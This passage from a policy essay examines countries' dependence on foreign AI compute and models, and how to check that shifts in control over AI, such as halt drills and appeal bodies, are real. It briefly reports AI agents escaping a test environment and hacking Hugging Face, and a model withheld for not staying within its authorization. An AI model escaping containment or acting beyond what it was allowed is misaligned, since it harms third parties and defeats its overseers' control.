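| Rent a closed model (no change) | Usage fees | The developer and its government | Within a day |
| National compute | A few million dollars to several billion | Foreign chips, often a foreign operator | Over years, if the state runs the site |
| Pooled regional compute | Billions, shared among members | Foreign chips and the host country | Over years, or at once if the host blocks access |
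| Open-weight models | Free to download, but not to run | Chips and the next release | Gradually, as the model falls behind |
| Supply chokepoint | Years of investment, and lost sales when used | Most other parts of the supply chain | As soon as the other side retaliates |
| Access treaty | Concessions to the supplier | The supplier's good faith | After any notice the treaty requires |

**National compute.** *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index from the American think tank CNAS, tracks 185 government-backed projects up to June 2026. Ten countries account for about 90% of the disclosed investment, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone for nearly two-thirds. About half of the infrastructure and model projects have an American partner. For example, Abu Dhabi's $3.54 billion "sovereign" cloud keeps government data in the emirate, but the American company Oracle operates the service, which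 runs on Nvidia chips. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* points out that Nvidia has been a main promoter and beneficiary of the idea of AI sovereignty.

A country can still do useful work with fairly little compute. A South Korean group led by SK Telecom trained a large model in about 73 days with at most 1,536 Nvidia chips, less than a thousandth of the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. A country that owns its chips is also much safer from a sudden cut-off. A letter like the one of 12 June can stop access to a model within a day, but a ban on new chips leaves the old ones running for years, which gives the country time to negotiate or find another supplier.

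Brookings (2026) concludes that almost no country could control every layer of AI on its own. Trying can be a mistake if it means using worse systems. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* argues that a country without access to the best AI also loses sovereignty, because it becomes less able to defend itself or run public services. That is a good reason to keep renting the best models for most work, but it doesn't justify leaving a hospital without a substitute for the model it rents.

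**Pooled compute.** Suppose ten countries can each afford 2,000 chips. If they share one data centre, each can use all 20,000 chips for about five weeks a year and train a model ten times as large as it could have trained with its own chips in the same time. Sharing helps less with services that run every day, since a hospital needs its chips all year. It may also fail in an emergency, when every member wants the chips at once and the host can put its own needs first.

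The EU plans to make €20 billion available for up to five large sites, according to Deloitte, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that construction had not begun more than a year after the announcement. A smaller pool might be enough to make dependence reversible. Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* proposes sharing just enough compute to do this, because a company can ignore a country's rules if the country has nothing to fall back on. Members could keep this reserve for essential services and continue renting the rest of what they need.

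Anyone who had downloaded an open-weight model and owned the hardware to run it could have kept working through the June cut-off. These models are only a few months behind the best closed ones, which is good enough for much of what a hospital or benefits office does. No government can recall downloaded copies. The November rule formally removed an American control on the weights of advanced closed models, though officials had already stopped enforcing it.

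But a developer can stop publishing new versions, and older ones slowly fall behind. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and the National Law Review warns that businesses subject to American export rules may break those rules by dealing with Chinese models. Even national projects often start from a foreign model. Singapore's SEA-LION now uses one from the Chinese company Alibaba, as does a reasoning model from the United Arab Emirates. The people running these projects can retrain the models freely, but may not notice every inherited bias or hidden behaviour.

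China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, which chips and data centres need. In October 2025 it announced much wider export controls on them. Within weeks, China and the United States agreed to a truce in which China suspended those controls for a year and the United States suspended a rule that would have restricted thousands more Chinese-owned companies. China used its control of a supply chokepoint to get this concession without a vote or a court ruling, but few countries could do the same.

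The Netherlands is in a weaker position, even though the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. The machines contain American parts, and since 2019 the Dutch government has blocked their sale to China under American pressure. A chokepoint gives a country much less power if another country can cut off the supplies it depends on. Using a chokepoint also encourages customers to look for alternatives, as Japan did after China restricted rare earth exports in 2010.

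Hosting data centres also gives countries some leverage, with the same limits as bargaining over any fixed site. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think a group of hosts with even a single-digit percentage of the world's compute could do real harm by threatening to take it offline. The group would have to convince companies that the threat was serious without deterring them from building there in the first place.

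Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* suggests an agreement modelled on the International Energy Agency, which oil-importing countries founded after the 1973 crisis. The agency's members must hold emergency reserves and help one another during shortages. Computing time can't be stored like oil, but a treaty could require developers to leave a working copy of a model with a trusted body in each member country, for use only if the developer withdraws access. Developers would worry about theft because every extra copy would make the weights harder to protect.

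A notice period would be easier to agree on. With 90 days' warning, most users could have switched to another model in June. But the United States would probably insist on an exception for urgent dangers, which it could have used in June. For the treaty to be worth much, someone other than the supplier would have to judge whether the danger was urgent, or the exception would at least need a time limit. The treaty would also need a penalty that mattered to the supplier, such as losing access to something the other members controlled.

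### A coalition of democracies

Some writers think the main danger is that compute will move to authoritarian states, and they want to keep most of it in a group of democracies. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that countries with data centres and leading developers will strongly influence which safety tests and uses become standard. Authoritarian governments could use AI to control people more cheaply. They also tend to hide failures, as the Soviet Union did at Chernobyl, which makes a serious accident more likely. If the AI race is close, democracies will be tempted to take risks too, whereas a clear lead would give them time to be careful.

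They don't think the United States can build enough by itself. Its allies have land, electricity, money and important parts of the supply chain, and could gain a say in how AI develops by contributing them. Members would speed up permits for one another's projects, do safety research together and agree on how to report incidents.

Countries left outside the coalition can accept much of this and still object to the result. A democratic government answers to its own voters, and people elsewhere can't remove it however badly it treats them. The measures of 2026 also applied to democracies as well as dictatorships. The June letter applied to all foreigners, including citizens of close allies, and the November rule covers Brazil and Indonesia, which both hold competitive elections. A democracy could also be left out for being poor, since a poor country with an unreliable power supply may have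 nothing the coalition wants.

Outsiders can also turn to Chinese companies, which offer cheap open-weight models that Washington can't switch off. A coalition that makes access to its own AI uncertain will make those models more attractive. It could also speed up the race it was meant to calm if China responds to the coalition's growing lead by taking more risks.

Defenders of the coalition can answer that the alternatives are worse. Anthropic challenged its own government in court in 2026 and won part of its case, and it is hard to imagine a Chinese company doing the same in China. A country that must depend on another may reasonably prefer one with independent judges, a free press and elections. If every country received an equal share of compute, some of it would go to governments that imprison their critics.

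These are good reasons to keep the most advanced chips away from some governments, but they don't justify leaving the others without secure access. The coalition could reserve part of its new capacity each year for non-members, promise notice before cutting anyone off, and let an independent panel hear complaints. Members would give up some compute and some freedom to act quickly, but outsiders would have less reason to turn to China. Outsiders would still need a way to check that the coalition was providing the promised capacity.

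## Checking that a reversal is real and lasts

Outsiders can check whether promised computing capacity is available by running jobs on it. A transfer of control is harder to check, because a former holder can lose a title or a vote and still decide what happens. For example, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in 2023 but had to reinstate him within five days.

### Four questions about a change of control

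A checker should begin by writing down the decision the objector complained about, such as whether a developer may release a model or whose work runs first in a data centre. The checker can then ask:

1. Who, by name, can now stop that decision?
2. Has that person or body used the power, or tested it in front of an outsider?
3. Could the new holder carry on if the former holder stopped supplying it?
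4. Could the next objector challenge the new holder in turn?

Rosenbacke and colleagues count people as having control only if they can interrupt a decision in time to change the outcome. They want every AI developer, investor and regulator to answer three questions in public. Who inside the organisation can reject a decision, and who is accountable for approving it? Who outside the organisation checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it? The third question matters for reversals because a power to stop a model is of little use if it takes six months to exercise and the developer replaces the model sooner.

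They accept an answer only if it contains a person's name, the date the arrangement took effect, a number that others can measure, and a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation. An organisation that has never stopped anything may say so. They find the number of decisions changed after a challenge most informative. A count of stops is ambiguous, since frequent stops may result from vigilant supervision or from careless earlier work. But a company could inflate the count of changed decisions by submitting drafts it always meant to change, so a checker should also look for changes that were against the company's interests, such as delaying a release.

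If an outside supervisor can order a developer to halt a model, a useful drill of that power would start at a time the developer did not choose. An observer would record how long the model took to stop, whether copies on rented hardware also stopped, and whether the same work resumed elsewhere. A developer that cooperates with a ten-minute drill might still resist an order that would cost it a year's revenue. The Swiss financial regulator used many of its powers over Credit Suisse but never the strongest one, and the bank collapsed in 2023.

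Having the means to stop a system is also different from having the authority to order a stop. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists a tool called Control Room, announced on 9 November 2026, for tracking and stopping AI workloads. Such a tool is necessary, but a checker still has to find out who may order its use and whether the chief executive can overrule them.

A challenger that has won the right to make the rules can easily forget to check who controls the supplies. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined twelve projects that evaluated AI for African languages or settings. African researchers who designed an evaluation but did not control its computing power, funding or model access had partial independence at most. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part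 of independence, but the cases still show how the dependence works. In a joint exercise between government AI safety institutes in 2025, Kenya's institute wrote new tests on fraud and phishing, but Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and its reports do not record Kenya running any models. A new holder that sets policy for a data centre its predecessor still operates is in much the same position.

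### What publication can do alone

For now, Rosenbacke and colleagues ask developers only to publish their answers. Later, a contract would give an outsider the power to stop a decision, and a law would make the arrangement last. They defend this modest start by listing fifty older mechanisms, including the football referee and the cord that lets any Toyota worker halt the production line. They say almost all of them began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for others.

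Readers can't check that finding from the list, because it gives the idea behind each mechanism and a reference but not who started the mechanism or who else had to agree. Some entries seem to be counterexamples. The list traces both the ombudsman and the rule that a minister must countersign the king's decisions to Sweden's 1809 constitution, and missile-site inspections to a 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. The paper calls its examples illustrative and discloses that three of its four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions. Starting small may still be sensible, but the fifty mechanisms don't establish that it usually works.

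Publication cannot stop anything by itself. People can ask a named person for an explanation, but somebody else needs the power to impose a consequence. A developer that times its own safety checks can choose when to start counting, and one that publishes a limit voluntarily can withdraw it. Published explanations may also make people too trusting. Researchers studying automated investment advice found that explanations written to meet legal requirements sometimes increased customers' trust without improving their understanding.

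A published promise is more useful to a challenger who already has a law to rely on. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI because its AI agents had escaped a test environment in July and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the state claims that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive. Those promises gave the attorney general something to compare with the company's conduct, but he also needed a law against unfair and fraudulent business practices and the authority to sue under it. No court has yet tested his allegations, and OpenAI says he has singled it out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified.

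### When the choice moves out of reach

A challenger can win the right to influence a decision and then find that a technical setting determines the result. In *Agentic AI*, Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026) studied this in four older technologies meant to act for their users: ad blockers, recommendation systems, automated investment advisers and spam filters.

Ad blockers originally relied on lists of advertising sites that volunteers maintained in public. Anyone who disagreed with a list could argue for a change or copy the list and edit it. In 2019 Google announced a new design for extensions to its Chrome browser. Extensions had been able to inspect each request a web page made and cancel it. Under the new design, they must give Chrome a limited set of rules in advance, and Chrome applies them. This reduced what ad blockers could do, although Google did not ban any of them.

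Google's stated reasons were security and speed, and both had some basis. Malicious extensions could abuse the old powers, and about 90% of the blocking rules on the main public list went unused in typical browsing. But Google also sells more of the advertising that these lists block than anyone else. The same lists still work in full in Firefox, which kept the old design. This is good evidence that the change in Chrome, rather than some weakness in the lists, made them less effective there.

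Spam filtering changed in a similar way. In the 1990s volunteers kept shared lists of abusive senders, and people argued in public about who belonged on them. As spammers grew more sophisticated, large email providers turned to filters trained on data that only they held. Users got much cleaner inboxes, but small senders can no longer find out why their messages disappear. The main industry forum that sets standards is closed to most of these senders.

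In both cases, companies settled a public dispute through technical design. Neither had to get around a court order or regulation, so the cases show how a choice can move out of public reach, but not how a remedy fails. Investor protection is a closer example. The European MiFID II rules require firms to assess how much risk a client can bear and to document how they did so. Audits of automated advisers found that some questions had no effect on a client's risk category, and that two firms could give clients in the same category very different portfolios. Many clients also kept the firm's default mix of investments. Firms could meet the rule's formal requirements and still make the important choices when they wrote the questionnaire and set the defaults.

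Gamba and colleagues think regulated companies tend to move disputed choices to a level the rule doesn't cover. They see early signs of this under the EU's Digital Services Act, which makes large platforms document how they rank content. Auditors have had trouble matching that documentation to what the platforms actually show people. This evidence shows where companies had discretion after the rules took effect, but not that they moved it there in response, because their questionnaires may have been vague and their rankings opaque all along. Settling that would require comparing the same firms before and after a rule. The result is equally disappointing for an objector either way, but the remedy may differ, since a merely careless company might improve if a regulator asked for more detail.

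An AI developer would have many ways to get around a court-ordered reversal. If a court gave an outside panel a veto over every new model, the developer could release the same improvements as an update to an old model, which the panel couldn't veto. If the veto also covered updates, the developer could leave the model unchanged and give it access to more tools.

Companies are already settling some of these details for AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. In November 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect agents to outside services, and a year later gave it to a new industry body, the Agentic AI Foundation. Anyone may propose a change to the protocol, but large technology companies hold the seats on the board that controls the foundation's budget and membership rules. A user harmed by a decision about the protocol has no formal way to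 contest it. So even if a hospital wins the right to change AI provider, the new provider could decide which of the hospital's own systems the agent may use.

A checker can look for this problem by measuring the result the objector wanted instead of reading compliance reports. If the complaint was that a cloud company gave its own developers priority, the checker could submit identical jobs from inside and outside the company and compare the waiting times. If the result hasn't changed, the checker should then list every setting that affects whether the remedy produces the result, and find out who controls each one.

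### Appeals that change nothing

A holder can also keep control by hearing objections and then ignoring them. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, calls this "legitimacy laundering". An institution that lets AI make its decisions sets up an appeals channel. People see their objections recorded and apparently reviewed, but don't notice that the reviewers are also AI systems and that hardly any appeals succeed. They become more willing to accept the system, and the institution uses their acceptance to hand more decisions to AI. On this view, an appeals channel can leave people with less control than they would have without one.

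Sahoo has no data on appeals to support this. The paper relies partly on a simulation in which an institution's ability to challenge AI shrinks each year as it delegates more decisions and its own skills go unused. Nothing in the equation can make that ability grow, so the decline is assumed. The published equations also contain no term for appeals. The paper's one historical case is meant to test a different claim, that crises crowd out long-term planning. The paper says American federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, and from 86% of the federal budget to 52%. These figures look wrong, because they imply a total budget of about $175 billion, a small fraction of its real size.

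Part of the argument has better evidence elsewhere. Abiri cites a study in China which found that orderly legal procedure made people see a policy as more legitimate, even when the policy was online censorship and the procedure came without guaranteed rights or independent courts. He also cites the sociologist Lauren Edelman, who found that organisations can win deference by displaying policies, training and review boards that change little in practice. These findings support the claim that procedure can win acceptance for decisions it does not change, but they do not show that institutions then delegate more, which is what would make an appeals channel worse than none.

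People may also be right to accept a decision after a fair hearing, even if they lose. An appeals body that rarely overturns decisions might be a sham, or it might be reviewing decisions that were mostly correct. Suppose 1,000 people appeal and 20 succeed. Independent reviewers could decide a random sample of 200 rejected appeals again. If they found 4 mistakes, the appeals body would have left about 20 errors uncorrected among the 980 rejections. If they found 60, it would have left about 294, and the 20 successful appeals would mainly make the process look fair.

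Abiri suggests simpler tests. The company should not be able to choose which cases the reviewers hear, the reviewers should have a guaranteed right to see the full record, and outsiders should be able to trace a successful appeal to a remedy or a new rule. Facebook's Oversight Board has made the company's decisions more transparent, but critics have found that it depends on the company to provide data and act on its rulings.

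### The questions applied to five cases

The table applies the four questions to one decision in each case. For Intel, the change is the US government's stake, which the government still held in 2026. "Not shown" means there is no public evidence either way.

| Case, date and decision | Can someone else stop it? | Has anyone used or tested that power? | Can the new holder do without the old one? | Can the next objector act? |
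|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat, 1979: running the satellite network | Yes. Other members could outvote the United States | Partly. Comsat lost its management role, but only because its term ended | Partly. Intelsat had its own executive but still relied on American rockets | Yes, if it was a member government |
| AT&T, 1984–2004: connecting rival long-distance companies | Yes. Seven regional companies now owned the local lines | Yes. Rivals won more than half of long-distance revenue | Partly. AT&T kept the factories that had made most of the regional companies' equipment | Partly. Rivals gained a right to lease lines, which a court later weakened |
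| OpenAI, November 2026: releasing a model | Yes. The Foundation's safety committee can hold a model back | Not shown. The company's own staff explained its best-known delay | No. The Foundation needs the company's staff and its suppliers' compute | Partly. A state attorney general can sue, but donors usually cannot |
| Internet root zone, 2026: changing the list of domains | Yes. ICANN decides, and its participants can remove its board | Partly. ICANN refused a request from Ukraine, which did not test whether it could refuse the United States | Partly. An American company still publishes the file | Partly. Users and domain registries share real powers, but governments mostly advise |
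| Intel stake, 2026: closing a factory | No. The government has no board seat and votes with the board on most matters | No. It has no veto to test | No. Intel's managers still run the company | No. The stake gives citizens no forum |

The marks for Intel reflect that the stake gave the public almost no formal control, not that it was a bad investment. The golden share in U.S. Steel would score better on whether the control has been used, since the company has already backed down once when the government objected.

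OpenAI is the hardest case to judge. Its safety committee has had the power to delay a release since 2024, when Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman*. The conditions that Delaware's attorney general obtained in 2025 also entitle the Foundation to use the company's research, intellectual property and operational resources, as Cozen O'Connor's *CA And DE AGs Secure Safety And Oversight Commitments* (2025) explains. But Microsoft received about 27% of the company and keeps some rights to OpenAI's products through 2032, according to Castanet's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. The Foundation would still have to honour those rights even if it replaced every director.

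In September 2026 OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, who said the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization". OpenAI had also paused training of its most advanced models and said it would resume when it was confident in its additional safeguards (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*). These decisions show that OpenAI can stop itself. The committee may have been behind the delay, but neither article credits it, and OpenAI's managers apparently decide when training resumes.

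California's lawsuit shows that a later objector can act, at least if it is an attorney general. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports that the state is suing both OpenAI and the Foundation that is supposed to supervise it, and that it accuses OpenAI of obstructing its inquiries. The reported claims are public nuisance and unfair business practices, not a breach of the 2025 conditions. Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности* reports that Public Citizen and other non-profits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX a few days earlier to suspend AI development. If a court lets that case proceed, OpenAI's mark for the next objector should rise, because people outside government would also have a forum.

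### Where careful judges could disagree

Many of these marks depend on which decision the judge has in mind. The AT&T case gets good marks if the complaint was about long-distance calls and bad marks if it was about local ones. Judges could also disagree about how serious a remaining dependence is. One might give the root zone a "yes" for independence because ICANN could find another company to publish the file, while another might give it a "no" because American courts can still give ICANN orders.

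The answers also depend on the date of the check. In 1970, under its interim terms, Intelsat would have received a "no" for the power to stop a decision, and AT&T's marks would be different after the mergers of 2005 and 2006. To find out whether a change lasts, a checker should repeat the questions when the holder first wants something its supervisor opposes, when a major contract comes up for renewal, and when the people in charge leave.

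Adan and colleagues offer a reasonable way to handle disagreement. Three researchers marked every project separately, using the same written definitions, then discussed their differences until they agreed. A checker should also publish the original marks, because they show which judgements were close.

Adding up the marks would be a mistake, because a holder with two clear passes and two failures might have no real control if one failure is that it can't replace the former holder's staff.

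### What famous cases cannot show

All five cases involved some formal change, so they can't be used to estimate how often challengers achieve one. A table of reversals excludes failed challenges, such as the suit against IBM and the United Nations Charter review that never took place.

Famous cases can also make success look much more common than it is. Suppose 100 groups challenge a powerful holder and 10 succeed. Historians write about 8 of the successes and 9 of the 90 failures. A reader who knows only those 17 cases would put the success rate at 47%, when it is 10%. Rosenbacke and colleagues' collection of fifty mechanisms probably has the same bias, because they ranked the mechanisms by how familiar each would be to a general reader, and few readers know about rules that failed and disappeared.

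Five cases would be too few even without this bias. If all five had passed every question, the true success rate could still be as low as 55%, because at that rate five randomly drawn cases would all succeed about one time in twenty.

A better estimate would start from a complete list, such as every monopoly case that one competition authority opened over thirty years, or every treaty of one type with a review clause. Researchers would follow each one to its end, including those the challengers abandoned, and ask the four questions again ten years later. Even that list would omit challenges that people never brought because no forum would hear them.
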